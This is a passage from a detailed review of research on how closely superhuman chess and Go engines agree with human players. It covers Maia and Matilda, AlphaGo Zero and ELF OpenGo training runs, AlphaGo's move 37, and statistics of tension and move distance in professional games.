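Matilda works in three stages. A version of Maia-3, which Carlson leaves unchanged, takes the position and the players' ratings and proposes its sixteen most likely moves. Stockfish then searches those moves to depth 14 and scores each one. Finally, a small network trained on human games uses both sets of information to raise or lower the probability of each move. Before training, this network makes no adjustments, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3.

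To isolate the effect of the engine scores, Carlson trained two copies of the model on the same data with the same random seed, one with the scores and one without. He measured prediction error by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the move the person played. The scores cut this error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for 2900 to 3000 and by 9.6% above 3000. The copy without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. Using Leela's scores instead of Stockfish's cut the error by 2.5%, 5.1% and 6.6% for the same groups.

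The two results are compatible because the systems use search for different purposes. Maia with search plays the move its search favours, whether or not a person would play it. Matilda tries to predict the person's move, and it uses the engine's ranking as evidence, with a weight learned from human games. Carlson's counts imply that players above 2800 played Stockfish's first choice about 49% of the time. Maia-3 alone matches about 61% of moves in that rating range, and Matilda 63%. Stockfish's first choice is therefore a worse predictor of these players' moves than Maia-3, but Stockfish's ranking contains information about their moves that Maia-3 lacks.

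The players differ as well. Maia's networks cover players up to 1900, while Matilda's gains are for some of the best blitz players in the world. Matilda improves on Maia-3 by less than 1% at every level from 2500 to 2800 and by more than 4% just above that. This jump doesn't show that engine scores only help to predict elite players, because Carlson had Stockfish evaluate blitz positions only for players rated 2800 or more. Below 2800, only the slower rapid games of players above 2500 had scores, and they make up about 6% of the data from 2500 upward. For players rated 2700 to 2800, Matilda cut the error by 0.4% in blitz and by 6.8% in rapid, partly because Maia-3 had trained only on blitz. Missing scores don't affect the rise from 2.3% to 9.6% above 2800, because every position there had scores. These data don't test whether engine scores would help to predict club players.

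Some of the supposedly human players may also have used engines. Engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw positions above 3000. Carlson removed these accounts, which left 105 players in that band of the test. Any cheats who had not been caught would still be in the data and would agree with Stockfish unusually often. Carlson points out that 91% of these players became easier to predict individually, so a handful of cheats is unlikely to have produced the whole effect. But his other evidence is weaker than he suggests. The engine scores helped most, by 41%, where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a mistake and the player chose Stockfish's move instead. He reads this as a sign of human calculation, but cheating would produce the same pattern.

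In about 5% of the positions, the move that Maia-3 predicted would be most popular was at least a pawn worse than the best candidate. Players rated above 2800 avoided the mistake 69% of the time, but the counts imply that they played Stockfish's first choice in only about 35% of these positions, compared with 50% elsewhere. Stockfish therefore agreed less with strong players where the popular move was bad, as expected from the theory. Part of the difference is automatic, because Stockfish's choice in these positions can never be the popular move.

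Carlson also had Stockfish search a sample of positions to depth 21. The deeper search picked the same best move as depth 14 in only 68% of positions. Using the deeper scores didn't change Matilda's improvement over Maia-3 for players rated between 2800 and 3000. Above 3000, it raised the improvement from 18.0% to 19.9%, so more search made the engine slightly more informative about the very best players.

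Matilda cannot show engine moves that no person would consider, because Stockfish scored only the sixteen moves that Maia-3 rated most likely. That restriction may also raise the 49% figure slightly. Carlson's comparison is the most recent of these and the only one with players near grandmaster strength or above. But he used Stockfish 15.1, several releases behind version 19, so it does not measure how often today's strongest engines play the same moves as those players.

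### The same test in Go

Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, replacing Maia-3 with KataGo's model of human players and Stockfish with a KataGo search. He used professional games from 2014–15 and 2025, and games played on the KGS server from 2005 to 2015 by amateurs ranked 5 dan or higher, near the top of the amateur scale. The last column shows how much the search scores reduced prediction error.

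| Players | Human model's accuracy | Reduction from search scores |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | 52.3% | −0.1% |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 53.5% | 0.0% |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 52.1% | 1.8% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 55.5% | 2.2% |

Players in the early professional games could not have copied or memorized superhuman moves, which helps with the worry about engine use. KataGo's evaluations still improved predictions of their moves, by nearly as much as for professionals in 2025. Some agreement between strong players and strong engines must therefore come from both finding the same good moves independently.

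The contrast between amateurs and professionals is less secure because Carlson tested the two groups differently. For the amateurs, he ran one search of 100 visits for each position and shared it among 24 candidate moves, so only about a third of the candidates received a score. For the professionals, he gave each of 16 candidates its own search of 150 visits. The amateur result may be zero because the evidence was weaker. He acknowledges this and describes the result as no measurable effect under that procedure.

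His counts also imply that professionals played the search's first choice about 33% of the time in 2014–15 and about 36% in 2025. Both figures are well below the 49% for elite chess players, but the figures for the two games are not directly comparable because Go positions offer many more legal moves and the search used a small network of ten blocks. The two Go figures come from the same engine and procedure, so the rise of about three points is a change in the players.

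## What self-play training records show in Go and chess

A system that learns by self-play starts with random moves and can end up stronger than any person. Its developers usually save copies of the network during training, so testing those copies can show whether the system moves further from human play as it gets stronger.

### AlphaGo Zero and professional moves

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how often three networks predicted the moves professionals played in games from the GoKifu collection. One network had trained on amateur games from the KGS server, and the other two only on AlphaGo Zero's games against itself.

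| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 3 days | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 49.0% |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 40 days, 29 million games | 51.3% |

The three-day self-play version, playing with search, overtook the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. The 40-day version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

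The 5.3-point gap between the first two rows is a one-time effect of not training on human games. The last two rows come closer to testing drift, and there the stronger network agreed with professionals more often, closing more than two fifths of the gap.

However, those two networks differed in more than strength. The second run lasted 13 times as long and produced six times as many games, its network had twice as many blocks, and the developers retuned the search settings before it began. Larger and better-designed networks tend to predict moves better whatever they train on. When both trained on human games, the 20-block network correctly predicted 60.4% of moves in amateur games it had not seen, compared with 55.9% for a 12-layer network of the older AlphaGo type. Size could therefore explain the whole 2.3-point rise in prediction accuracy between the self-play networks, and could even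 hide a fall caused by the longer training.

In another experiment, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games, varying only the design. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo and improved the prediction of professional moves. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600 Elo but made the predictions slightly worse. A system's agreement with people therefore depends on how it gets stronger as well as on how strong it becomes.

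The same networks also estimate who will win. On the professional games, the self-play networks had lower mean squared errors (0.177 and 0.180) than the human-trained network (0.207). One sentence in the paper's text has this the other way round, but its table of errors is clear. The self-play networks were thus worse at predicting a professional's next move but better at predicting the result, which suggests that their moves differed from professionals' partly because they evaluated positions better. The comparison favors them somewhat, because the human-trained network was trained with only a hundredth of the normal weight on game results, to keep it from memorizing the games.

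### Corner sequences that came and went

Go players call an established sequence of moves in a corner a joseki. Professionals know hundreds of them, so joseki are a good record of human habit. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked how often corner sequences appeared during AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run, counting rotated and mirrored versions as the same. The system found five joseki that are common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the attach and draw back. The timeline below combines their corner-sequence data with sample games and strength tests from the same run.

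| Hours of training | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | In a sample game, both sides greedily try to capture stones, like human beginners |
| 10 | The most frequent corner sequence uses a weak corner move |
| 19 | A sample game shows the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 36 | The program is stronger than AlphaGo Lee |
| 47 | The 3-3 invasion, also common among professionals, is the most frequent corner sequence |
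| After 47 | The program finds a new variation and comes to prefer it |
| 70 | A sample game has several battles and ends in a half-point win |
| 72 | The program beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |

In a 3-3 invasion, a player places a stone three lines from each edge, inside a corner where the opponent already has a stone, and takes the territory there. This became the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often about eleven hours after it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero was still playing human joseki (standard corner sequences) when it was already stronger than a world champion. It later switched from the professionals' usual version of the invasion to a variation that the developers describe as previously unknown.

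This is the clearest case in the training records of a system picking up a human habit and then giving it up as it improved, but it is a small case from a single run. Each sequence was rare, because the frequency scales in the plots stop at 0.4% for the five human joseki and 3.5% for the program's favourites. The most common sequence at any hour was therefore one of a great many. "Unknown" here means unknown to people in 2017, as professionals have since adopted corner sequences from engines.

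New joseki also have little effect on a move-matching score, because the test uses positions from human games. Suppose a network would leave a professional sequence at the sixth move. It misses that move, but the next test position includes the professional's move, and the network may predict the seventh move correctly. In a 150-move game, one such miss lowers the score by about 0.7 percentage points. In the system's own games, everything after the sixth move might have been different. A system can therefore play different joseki from professionals and still score nearly the same on human games.

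### ELF OpenGo's agreement over a whole run

Facebook's AI researchers rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go and measured its agreement with professionals throughout training (Tian, Ma and colleagues, *ELF OpenGo*, 2019). The run took 16 days and produced about 20 million self-play games. The network trained on 1.5 million minibatches of 2,048 positions each. It had 20 blocks throughout, so a change in size can't explain a change in agreement.

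Tian and colleagues compared the system's moves with those in a random sample of 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015, before professionals had strong engines to study. Agreement reached about 46% around minibatch 125,000, 8% of the way through the run, and then levelled off. If training went at an even pace, this happened within a day and a half, while they date superhuman performance to about the ninth day.

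The network continued to improve long after the plateau. Tian and colleagues played it against an earlier prototype that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The new network matched the prototype after about a million minibatches and won 60% of their games by the end of training. A gradual fall in agreement with human moves should have been visible over that time, because a sample of 1,000 games contains well over 100,000 moves and chance alone would shift the match rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

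ELF OpenGo's agreement with professional players rose early in training, as the theory predicts, but then levelled off instead of falling. Tian and colleagues infer that its later gains in strength may not have come from predicting professionals better, which fits the flat curve. But an overall percentage can hide a fall in agreement in positions where professionals tend to go wrong, if agreement rises enough elsewhere to offset it.

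Tian and colleagues also split the games into moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180 during the first third of training. They had expected the network to learn the endgame first, because at first it can learn only about a game's last moves from the final score, and that information then has to spread to earlier moves. Agreement did rise later for the opening, but it rose almost together for the other two stages. Agreement also settled at a different level for each stage, which Tian and colleagues attribute to early moves being more ambiguous.

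Some of the disagreement comes from the network's weaknesses. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board with a series of forced moves, and whether the chase succeeds often depends on stones far away. Beginners learn ladders after a few examples, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them. Tian and colleagues tested the network on 100 ladder positions and found that it still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the errors. So a superhuman system can play a move that no professional would choose because it missed something any club player would see.

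Training time is also only a rough measure of strength. ELF OpenGo's self-play Elo, calculated from games between successive versions, rose fairly steadily. Nash averaging, a method based on a tournament between all the versions, showed a loss of skill between minibatches 300,000 and 400,000 that did not appear in the Elo curve. A version could gain Elo by beating the one before it, even if it had become worse against older ones. Strength also varied considerably from one version to the next until the end of the run, so a small dip in agreement at one point in training would not necessarily mark a stronger network.

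### One engine and three centuries of professional games

The reverse comparison keeps the finished network fixed and varies the human players. A Facebook AI (2019) post about the project describes running ELF OpenGo on 87,000 games played between 1700 and 2018 and calculating how often the players chose its recommended move.

Human agreement with the superhuman engine's choices tended to increase over those three centuries. Players before 2016 had no strong Go engine to copy, so the increase before then must have come from people improving, or at least changing, on their own.

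The review found a sudden increase in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Facebook AI suggests that strong programs improved professional play, but adds that the correlation isn't conclusive because people might have improved for another reason. The timing fits copying better than gradual improvement.

Facebook AI treats rising agreement with the engine as rising quality of play. That is reasonable for a program that beats every professional, but it would count a good move as a failure whenever the engine preferred another. The researchers also found the move in each game that caused the largest drop in the engine's estimate of the player's winning chances. The size of this worst mistake grew and shrank repeatedly, and it was smallest in the late 1800s and the 2000s. Players could therefore come to match the engine more often without getting steadily better at avoiding large mistakes.

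Changes also differed between parts of the game. Honinbo Shusaku was a nineteenth-century Japanese professional and perhaps the most famous Go player in history. As his career went on, his play moved away from ELF OpenGo's choices in the opening but towards them in the middle game. ELF OpenGo also chose a different point, with high confidence, over his most celebrated move, the "ear-reddening" move, which he played at 17 against the much more established Gennan Inseki. People admire Shusaku's move for its brilliance, so a mismatch with a human expert doesn't show that the engine's move was the strange one.

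### Openings and concepts in chess

Silver, Hubert and colleagues took the twelve chess openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and plotted the share of AlphaZero's self-play games that used each one as training went on. AlphaZero discovered all twelve and played them frequently during training. It had no human games to copy, so it must have found these openings because they are good, or at least look good to a player who is still learning.

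An opening that AlphaZero played often during training may be one that it favoured for an hour and then abandoned. To test its skill in the twelve openings separately from its preference for them, Silver, Hubert and colleagues started a 100-game match against Stockfish from each one. AlphaZero won every match convincingly, so it could play these human openings at a superhuman level whether or not it would have chosen them.

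*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AlphaZero's play changed during training in the same way that human chess changed over its history. The researchers, who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took a set of positions, mostly from openings, and tracked the probability that AlphaZero's network gave to each move as it trained. They then compared these changes with the choices of top players over time. AlphaZero and human players developed in notably different ways, but there were also striking similarities.

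McGrath and colleagues also looked for human ideas inside the network. For a wide range of chess concepts, from whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to a complete evaluation of the position, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the network's internal activity. Many concepts could be estimated more accurately from this activity than from the raw board, so the network must have been computing something related to them. The estimates didn't match the concepts perfectly, and the researchers stress that a probe shows only correlation, so it can't prove that the network uses the concept to choose its moves.

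Researchers probed AlphaZero for chess concepts throughout its training. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early on, when its choice of moves was also changing quickly. Its evaluation depended mainly on material at first, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. Human beginners also tend to count pieces before they learn to judge king safety and mobility. A second training run from scratch developed the concepts in much the same way, so the game itself probably influences what a strong player learns, and in what order, more than chance does. That would explain why a system trained without human data ends up so close to people.

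AlphaZero's knowledge only partly matches human knowledge. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) compared AlphaZero's games with human games using spectral analysis, a method that breaks a large body of data into its main independent patterns, and found features in AlphaZero's games that the human games lacked. The researchers then extracted chess concepts from the network without naming them in advance. They kept only concepts that were new by the spectral test and that they could teach to another AI system. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied example positions to test whether people could understand and apply these concepts.

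This is good evidence that a superhuman chess system has some knowledge that people lack. It doesn't show whether the non-human part grows with strength, because the comparison is between AlphaZero's games and human games, not between weaker and stronger versions of AlphaZero. The probes and the spectral analysis are compatible, since a network can represent most of the concepts in a chess textbook and a few that no textbook contains.

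### Whether agreement falls at superhuman strength

In these records, overall agreement with human moves rises quickly, then levels off or rises a little more, with no continuing decline at superhuman strength. ELF OpenGo's agreement was flat for more than nine tenths of its training. The stronger of AlphaGo Zero's two networks agreed with human moves 2.3 points more than the weaker one, and Leela's agreement with human chess moves also rose with strength. Only particular habits, such as AlphaGo Zero's use of the common 3-3 invasion, peaked and then declined.

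Self-play training records are a limited test of superhuman play because the published figures for AlphaGo Zero describe the network without search. On its own, the 40-block network was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. The full program is far stronger, and its search can change which move it plays. Adding search to Maia, for example, made its moves match those of human players less often.

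In Carlson's Go experiment, the first choice of his KataGo search matched professionals of 2014–15 only about a third of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the self-play networks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because when several moves are nearly equal, his separate small searches can favour a different one from the professional's almost by chance. But they hint that search may lower agreement with human moves, so it would be unsafe to assume that a full program agrees with people as often as its network does.

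Researchers could run a better test with published training records. Facebook AI released the finished ELF OpenGo network along with about 1,500 intermediate versions and the 20 million games they played. Wu published KataGo's networks and training data from a run whose final version is stronger than ELF OpenGo. Researchers could have each version choose moves in the same pre-2016 professional games, once from its network alone and once with a fixed amount of search. They could then sort the positions by whether the professional had made a mistake, found the only good move or chosen among several equal moves. This would show whether the flat curve hides a fall in the positions where the professional made a mistake. Researchers could also use KataGo's model of human play to estimate how rare the mismatched moves are among professionals.

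## Expert verdicts on strange moves, and statistics of whole games

Experts can distinguish a slightly unusual choice from a move that makes commentators suspect a misclick, but a move-matching score can't. The move experts have discussed most is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

### Move 37

The game took place in Seoul on 10 March 2016, and AlphaGo played Black. Lee had a single white stone on the right-hand side, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played at P10, diagonally next to that stone and one line closer to the centre. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the stone toward the edge and lets the opponent take territory along the side in return for influence over the centre.

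Professionals thought a shoulder hit on the fifth line gave the opponent too much territory. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points of territory per stone, and a row on the fourth line encloses three, so a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives away more than one on the fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview with David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who recalls that Go players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Some spectators thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

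Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, recalls that the colleague narrating the match paused and then said he wouldn't expect to see the move in a human game. For the next hour or two, nobody in the room knew how it would turn out. A forum discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, describes how commentators first suspected a misclick, then called it a known bad move, and finally accepted it. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, who was advising the AlphaGo team, said it took him about ten seconds to see how the move worked. Plaat quotes a later commentary in which the stone, together with Black's position on the lower side, "casts an invisible net across the board". According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals were trying early fifth-line moves within months.

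### What "one in ten thousand" measured

Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, so it was a neural network's estimate, likely from AlphaGo's policy network, rather than a count of games. *Language Has Two Parameters* describes it as the chance that a professional would play the move. But if the developers trained the policy network as they had trained the previous version's, it learned from amateur games on the KGS server.

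The figure is also less remarkable than it sounds. After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board are empty. If a network gives 97% of its probability to the 20 most natural moves, the other 305 share the remaining 3%, or about 1 in 10,000 each. A legal move chosen at random would usually be about as improbable as move 37, but very few such moves are any good.

Human players also find good unusual moves. Google gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes AlphaGo's defeat to its search, which failed to recognize the importance of that move. Experts considered AlphaGo's moves 79 to 87 poor, and the program resigned once its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%.

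The rule of thumb for how many simulations a search runs before it first tries a rare move helps explain how AlphaGo could find move 37. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets its first visit after about a million simulations if the usual move looks better by 0.10, but after about 10,000 if the gap is only 0.01, which is plausible in an even game. According to the commentary in Plaat, AlphaGo discovered the move only when White played move 36. Until then, the position was one of many possible futures, and the search had probably spent too few simulations on it to try such an unlikely reply.

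### Later verdicts

Silver credits the shoulder hit with winning the game, and Plaat writes that it changed the game's course. A later analysis places the turning point thirteen moves after it. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) had KataGo evaluate every position in the game, using 500 visits for each. AlphaGo's winning chances started at about 40%, because White gets 7.5 points in compensation for moving second, and rose most at move 50, which Lee played. By KataGo's estimate, that move was Lee's worst mistake.

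The absence of a record jump in Black's estimated chances at move 37 is compatible with both an excellent move and an ordinary one. A strong engine's estimate already assumes that both sides will play well, so a good move that the engine expected doesn't change it. Black's estimated chances jump only when White makes a mistake or when the engine had overlooked Black's move.

Another analysis that includes move 37 gives even less evidence of the move's quality. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) ran later networks on the game and counted how often search chose the move that the network alone rated highest. It did so in 56% to 58% of cases, compared with 57% to 64% in a game at amateur level. These figures measure how often search overrules a network, so they would be the same if move 37 were a blunder.

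Without a reliable judge, experts often depend on the game's result. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo played another move that looked like a mistake. After AlphaGo won, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the apparent mistake could have been "a creative and effective new move". In a single week, AlphaGo played one strange move that experts came to admire, several that they judged poor and one that they couldn't classify, and they couldn't tell which was which from their surprise alone.

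### AlphaZero's reputation for human play

Experts called AlphaGo's move 37 inhuman, but the best-known expert remarks about AlphaZero's chess describe its style as more human. The Go experts were comparing AlphaGo with what teachers tell students, while the chess commentators were comparing AlphaZero with Stockfish 8. AlphaZero could seem human next to Stockfish and still be far from how any person plays.

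Leela, which copies AlphaZero's method, can be used to partly check the commentators' impression. In the Maia study, the strongest Leela network's best match rate with club players was about five percentage points higher than Stockfish's. This agrees with the commentators, although they were judging plans and sacrifices against a strong opponent, while the study counted single moves in amateur positions. If the commentators were right, the stronger program in the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish also played more like a human.

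### Collected surprises

Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists themselves. The rest come from interviews and publications, and for some of these the team asked the original researchers for more detail. They preferred cases in which the surprise came up during work on something else, and mostly left out tests that researchers had staged to see whether a system would do something alarming, such as blackmail.

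First-hand accounts can explain a strange choice better than a match score can. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the game without negotiation. When it played Germany, traditionally an army power, it built mainly fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. Zijlstra thinks experienced players could raise their average results by copying this opening, but he won't play it in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues suggest that such programs maximize the average result, while experienced people keep a safety margin against bad ones. The program's opening may therefore reflect a different attitude to risk rather than a deeper understanding of the game.

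People can also overstate a result when they recall it. In his interview, Silver says that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that people play, then discarded some in favour of its own. The published training record shows only five human joseki, from a three-day run.

A collection of surprises can't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the times a program did what everyone expected. The day after move 37, a blog post called *stonefight at the goke corral* (2016) credited AlphaGo with "many human-savvy moves" as well as some inhuman ones, but only the inhuman ones became famous. This kind of selection can even make a falling rate of strange moves look like a rising one. Suppose a weak engine plays one strange move in 50 and a strong engine one in 200. People dismiss the weak engine's strange moves as blunders because they lose games, but remember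 the strong engine's strange moves that win. A collection of famous moves would then suggest that strange moves become more common as engines get stronger, even though their rate fell by three quarters.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that a tendency toward unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, but their cases support only the weaker claim that it occurs in many kinds of system. Some of the surprises don't depart from human ideas. In one, researchers trained small programs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other. The programs arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating until the other player betrays you, which human theorists had described decades earlier.

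### Distances between stones

Statistics of whole games avoid this selection because they include ordinary moves too. Kwon (2020), in *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits*, measured the straight-line distance between each stone and the one the opponent had just played. A short distance usually means that the player replied locally rather than turning to another part of the board. Kwon compared 55 games that AlphaGo played against itself with 73,522 professional games from 1940 to early 2017 and more than 1.5 million games from two online servers.

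Long jumps were least common among online players, more common among professionals and most common in AlphaGo's games. AlphaGo differed more from the professionals than the professionals did from the online players. To check whether 55 games were enough, Kwon drew 55 games at random from each human group 10,000 times, and found that the professionals were extremely unlikely to produce a pattern like AlphaGo's by chance. Kwon concludes that long jumps reflect an ability to see the whole board, and that AlphaGo has far more of this ability than people do.

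The study has only one sample of AlphaGo's games, so it can't show whether jumps grew as the program improved. Kwon suggests testing this with games from a whole training run. The distances between professionals' stones hardly changed over half a century, and Kwon infers that human skill hardly changed either. But in Facebook AI's review of three centuries of professional games, players tended to choose a superhuman engine's moves more often over time. If professionals did improve while the distances stayed about the same, distance may be a poor measure of skill.

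### Tension on the Go board

Cerioli and colleagues measured a less visible property, which they call strategic tension. It is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board at once, and low when each area is settled or can be played separately. They calculate it for each position as follows:

1. KataGo predicts which player will end up owning each point.
2. The researchers divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested zones, which are empty areas where ownership is still uncertain.
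3. They add a stone at a random empty point, have KataGo predict ownership again, and repeat this for five different points.
4. They link two parts of the board strongly if the added stones tend to change the ownership of both. The link is stronger when the parts lie close together, when a zone is large, or when two linked groups are near capture.
5. They reduce all the links to one number, the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths.

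The eigenvalue grows when many parts depend on one another. If every link has strength 1, ten parts in five separate pairs have a tension of 1, while ten parts that all affect each other have a tension of 9. Cerioli and colleagues average the tension at each move over many games, then add the averages for the first 200 moves to get the "tension load".

The table lists the five kinds of game from highest tension to lowest, for most of a game.

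| Players | Games |
|---|---|
| Random play | Each move drawn at random from the legal moves |
| Mixed engines | 200 tournament games between programs ranging from amateur to superhuman strength |
| Leela Zero | An open-source Go engine with 200 visits per move |
| Professionals, 2016–2026 | Games from after AlphaGo |
| Professionals, 2000–2015 | Games from before AlphaGo |

Leela Zero is only slightly above recent professionals, around the middle of the game. The mixed engines are far above both, and they exceed random play after about move 130.

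Higher tension does not mean greater strength. Random play has the highest tension of the five because scattered stones form many weak groups that nobody settles. Beginners ranked 18 kyu, near the bottom of the amateur scale, have a much greater tension load than random play because they fight at close quarters and capture often. The load falls as rank improves, drops below random play at about 10 kyu and approaches the professional level among the best amateurs. A large distance from professional play is therefore not evidence of strength, since weak players can be far from it too.

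Cerioli and colleagues also ran KataGo against itself at different search budgets, a closer test of drift. They report that as the budget rose from 10 to 1,000 visits per move, the load fell smoothly, as it does with higher human rank, and stayed between the levels of recent professionals and the mixed engines. By this measure, a stronger KataGo plays more like a professional. The games all began with 15 moves from professional openings, so the result doesn't show how KataGo would open. When the researchers replaced some of KataGo's moves with random ones, the load rose.

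The mixed-engine games are a poor guide to how strong engines play, because the two programs often differed greatly in strength. When KataGo with 1,000 visits played KataGo with 2, the tension load was high, and the stronger side won by an average of 58 points. Cerioli and colleagues tried to rule out lopsided games as the explanation by comparing mixed-engine and professional games that ended with similar margins, and the mixed-engine games still had more tension. But the final margin is a weak check on whether two players are equally strong, because a winning engine often gives points away.

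### Conflicting results on move distance

The two Go studies seem to disagree. In Kwon's data, AlphaGo plays far more long jumps than professionals do, but Cerioli and colleagues found that Leela Zero's move distances stay close to human values. Their mixed engines play farther from the previous move, possibly because the opponents differed in strength. Games between KataGo with 2 visits and KataGo with 1,000 visits also had much longer distances. A difference in strength can't explain AlphaGo's jumps, since AlphaGo was playing itself.

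The choice of statistic could explain some of the difference. Kwon compared whole distributions, which show differences in rare long jumps clearly, while Cerioli and colleagues compared averages. For example, suppose professionals play 90 moves at a distance of 3 and 10 at a distance of 12, for an average of 3.9, while an engine plays 80 moves at 2 and 20 at 12, for an average of 4.0. The engine makes twice as many long jumps, but its average is almost the same.

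The programs also differ, since Leela Zero used only 200 visits per move and AlphaGo may have had its own playing style. Kwon's random draws guard against chance but not against a biased selection of the 55 games. Calculating Kwon's distribution for Leela Zero and KataGo at several search budgets would show which explanation is right.

The human data don't support a steady link between strength and distance from the previous move either. This distance rises with rank among amateurs, which agrees with Kwon. But professionals since 2016, who can study superhuman engines, play slightly closer to the previous move than earlier professionals did. Random play also has very long jumps between moves.

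### Professional tension since 1980

Cerioli and colleagues measured the tension load of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. It was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. The number of captured stones also rose, which brought professional games closer to those of engines. The researchers attribute the change to learning from AI, and argue that general improvement can't explain it because tension falls with skill among amateurs.

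The timing supports this only in part. They connect the rise after 2008 with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. The relation between tension and skill among amateurs may also not hold among professionals, who no longer make the beginner's mistakes that raise tension. Some of the increase could therefore come from changes in professional play unrelated to engines. The peak just after AlphaGo's victory is better evidence of the engines' influence.

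### Tension and captures in chess

*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) had earlier applied the same idea to chess. It measured tension from the links between pieces that attack or defend one another, and between pieces and the empty squares they control. The study compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela, played between 2019 and 2024. Tension peaked higher in the grandmasters' games, but the engines kept it high for longer. Random play again had the most tension.

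Capture rates are an even clearer example of a statistic that can fail to distinguish excellent play from terrible play. Captures made up 20.2% of moves in the human games, 13.0% in the engine games and 13.1% in random games. Random players rarely capture because most legal moves aren't captures, while engines probably do so because they can keep a complicated position under control without exchanging pieces. When the researchers made random players capture as often as engines do at each stage of the game, tension was only slightly lower than in purely random games and well above the level in real engine games.

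Game length may exaggerate the gap in capture rate between people and engines. Engine games were longer on average, and longer games tend to have lower capture rates because a chess game can have at most 30 captures. For example, 20 captures are 20% of the plies in a 100-ply game but only 12.5% in a 160-ply game. But engine games also had more pieces on the board than human games at the same stage, so length can't explain the whole difference.

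Unlike in Go, tension load in chess rises with strength. It increased almost linearly with rating for Lichess players between 1000 and 2700, and with search depth when Stockfish played itself. The tournament engines sustained more tension than the best grandmasters, which is the closest thing to drift in these whole-game statistics. But they differ from grandmasters in the same direction that grandmasters differ from club players. The Stockfish self-play evidence is also fairly weak, because depth explained only about half the variation between settings and each setting had just 120 games.

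Stockfish limited to depths of 1 to 5 also had a higher load than people with the same estimated rating, although the researchers call their ratings for such shallow searches rough approximations. A difference at equal strength can't result from the engine being stronger.

By contrast, the highest tension reached during a game rose with human rating but fell slightly as Stockfish searched deeper. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the peak in human games to opening preparation, since strong players memorize long, complicated lines and steer their opponents into them. Their Stockfish games started from the first 12 plies of games between top players, but human preparation can last until about ply 40, so the engine chose its own moves during most of the period in which grandmasters rely on memory.

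## How professionals changed after the engines arrived

Before AlphaGo, which beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016, no Go program was as strong as a leading professional. Because AlphaGo arrived at a known time, researchers can treat this as a natural experiment and compare professional play before and after it. Human play has been changing too, which affects every measure of how far engines have drifted from it.

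### The quality and novelty of professional moves

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The games came from Games of Go on Disk (GoGoD), a commercial database, and the researchers used only the first 60 moves of each. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The decision quality of the professional's move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the professional's, the quality is 97.

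Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the tenth was new, the novel move is move 10. The novelty index is 60 minus that number, so players score higher when they leave known sequences sooner. The index tends to fall over time even if players don't change, because each year adds more sequences to the database.

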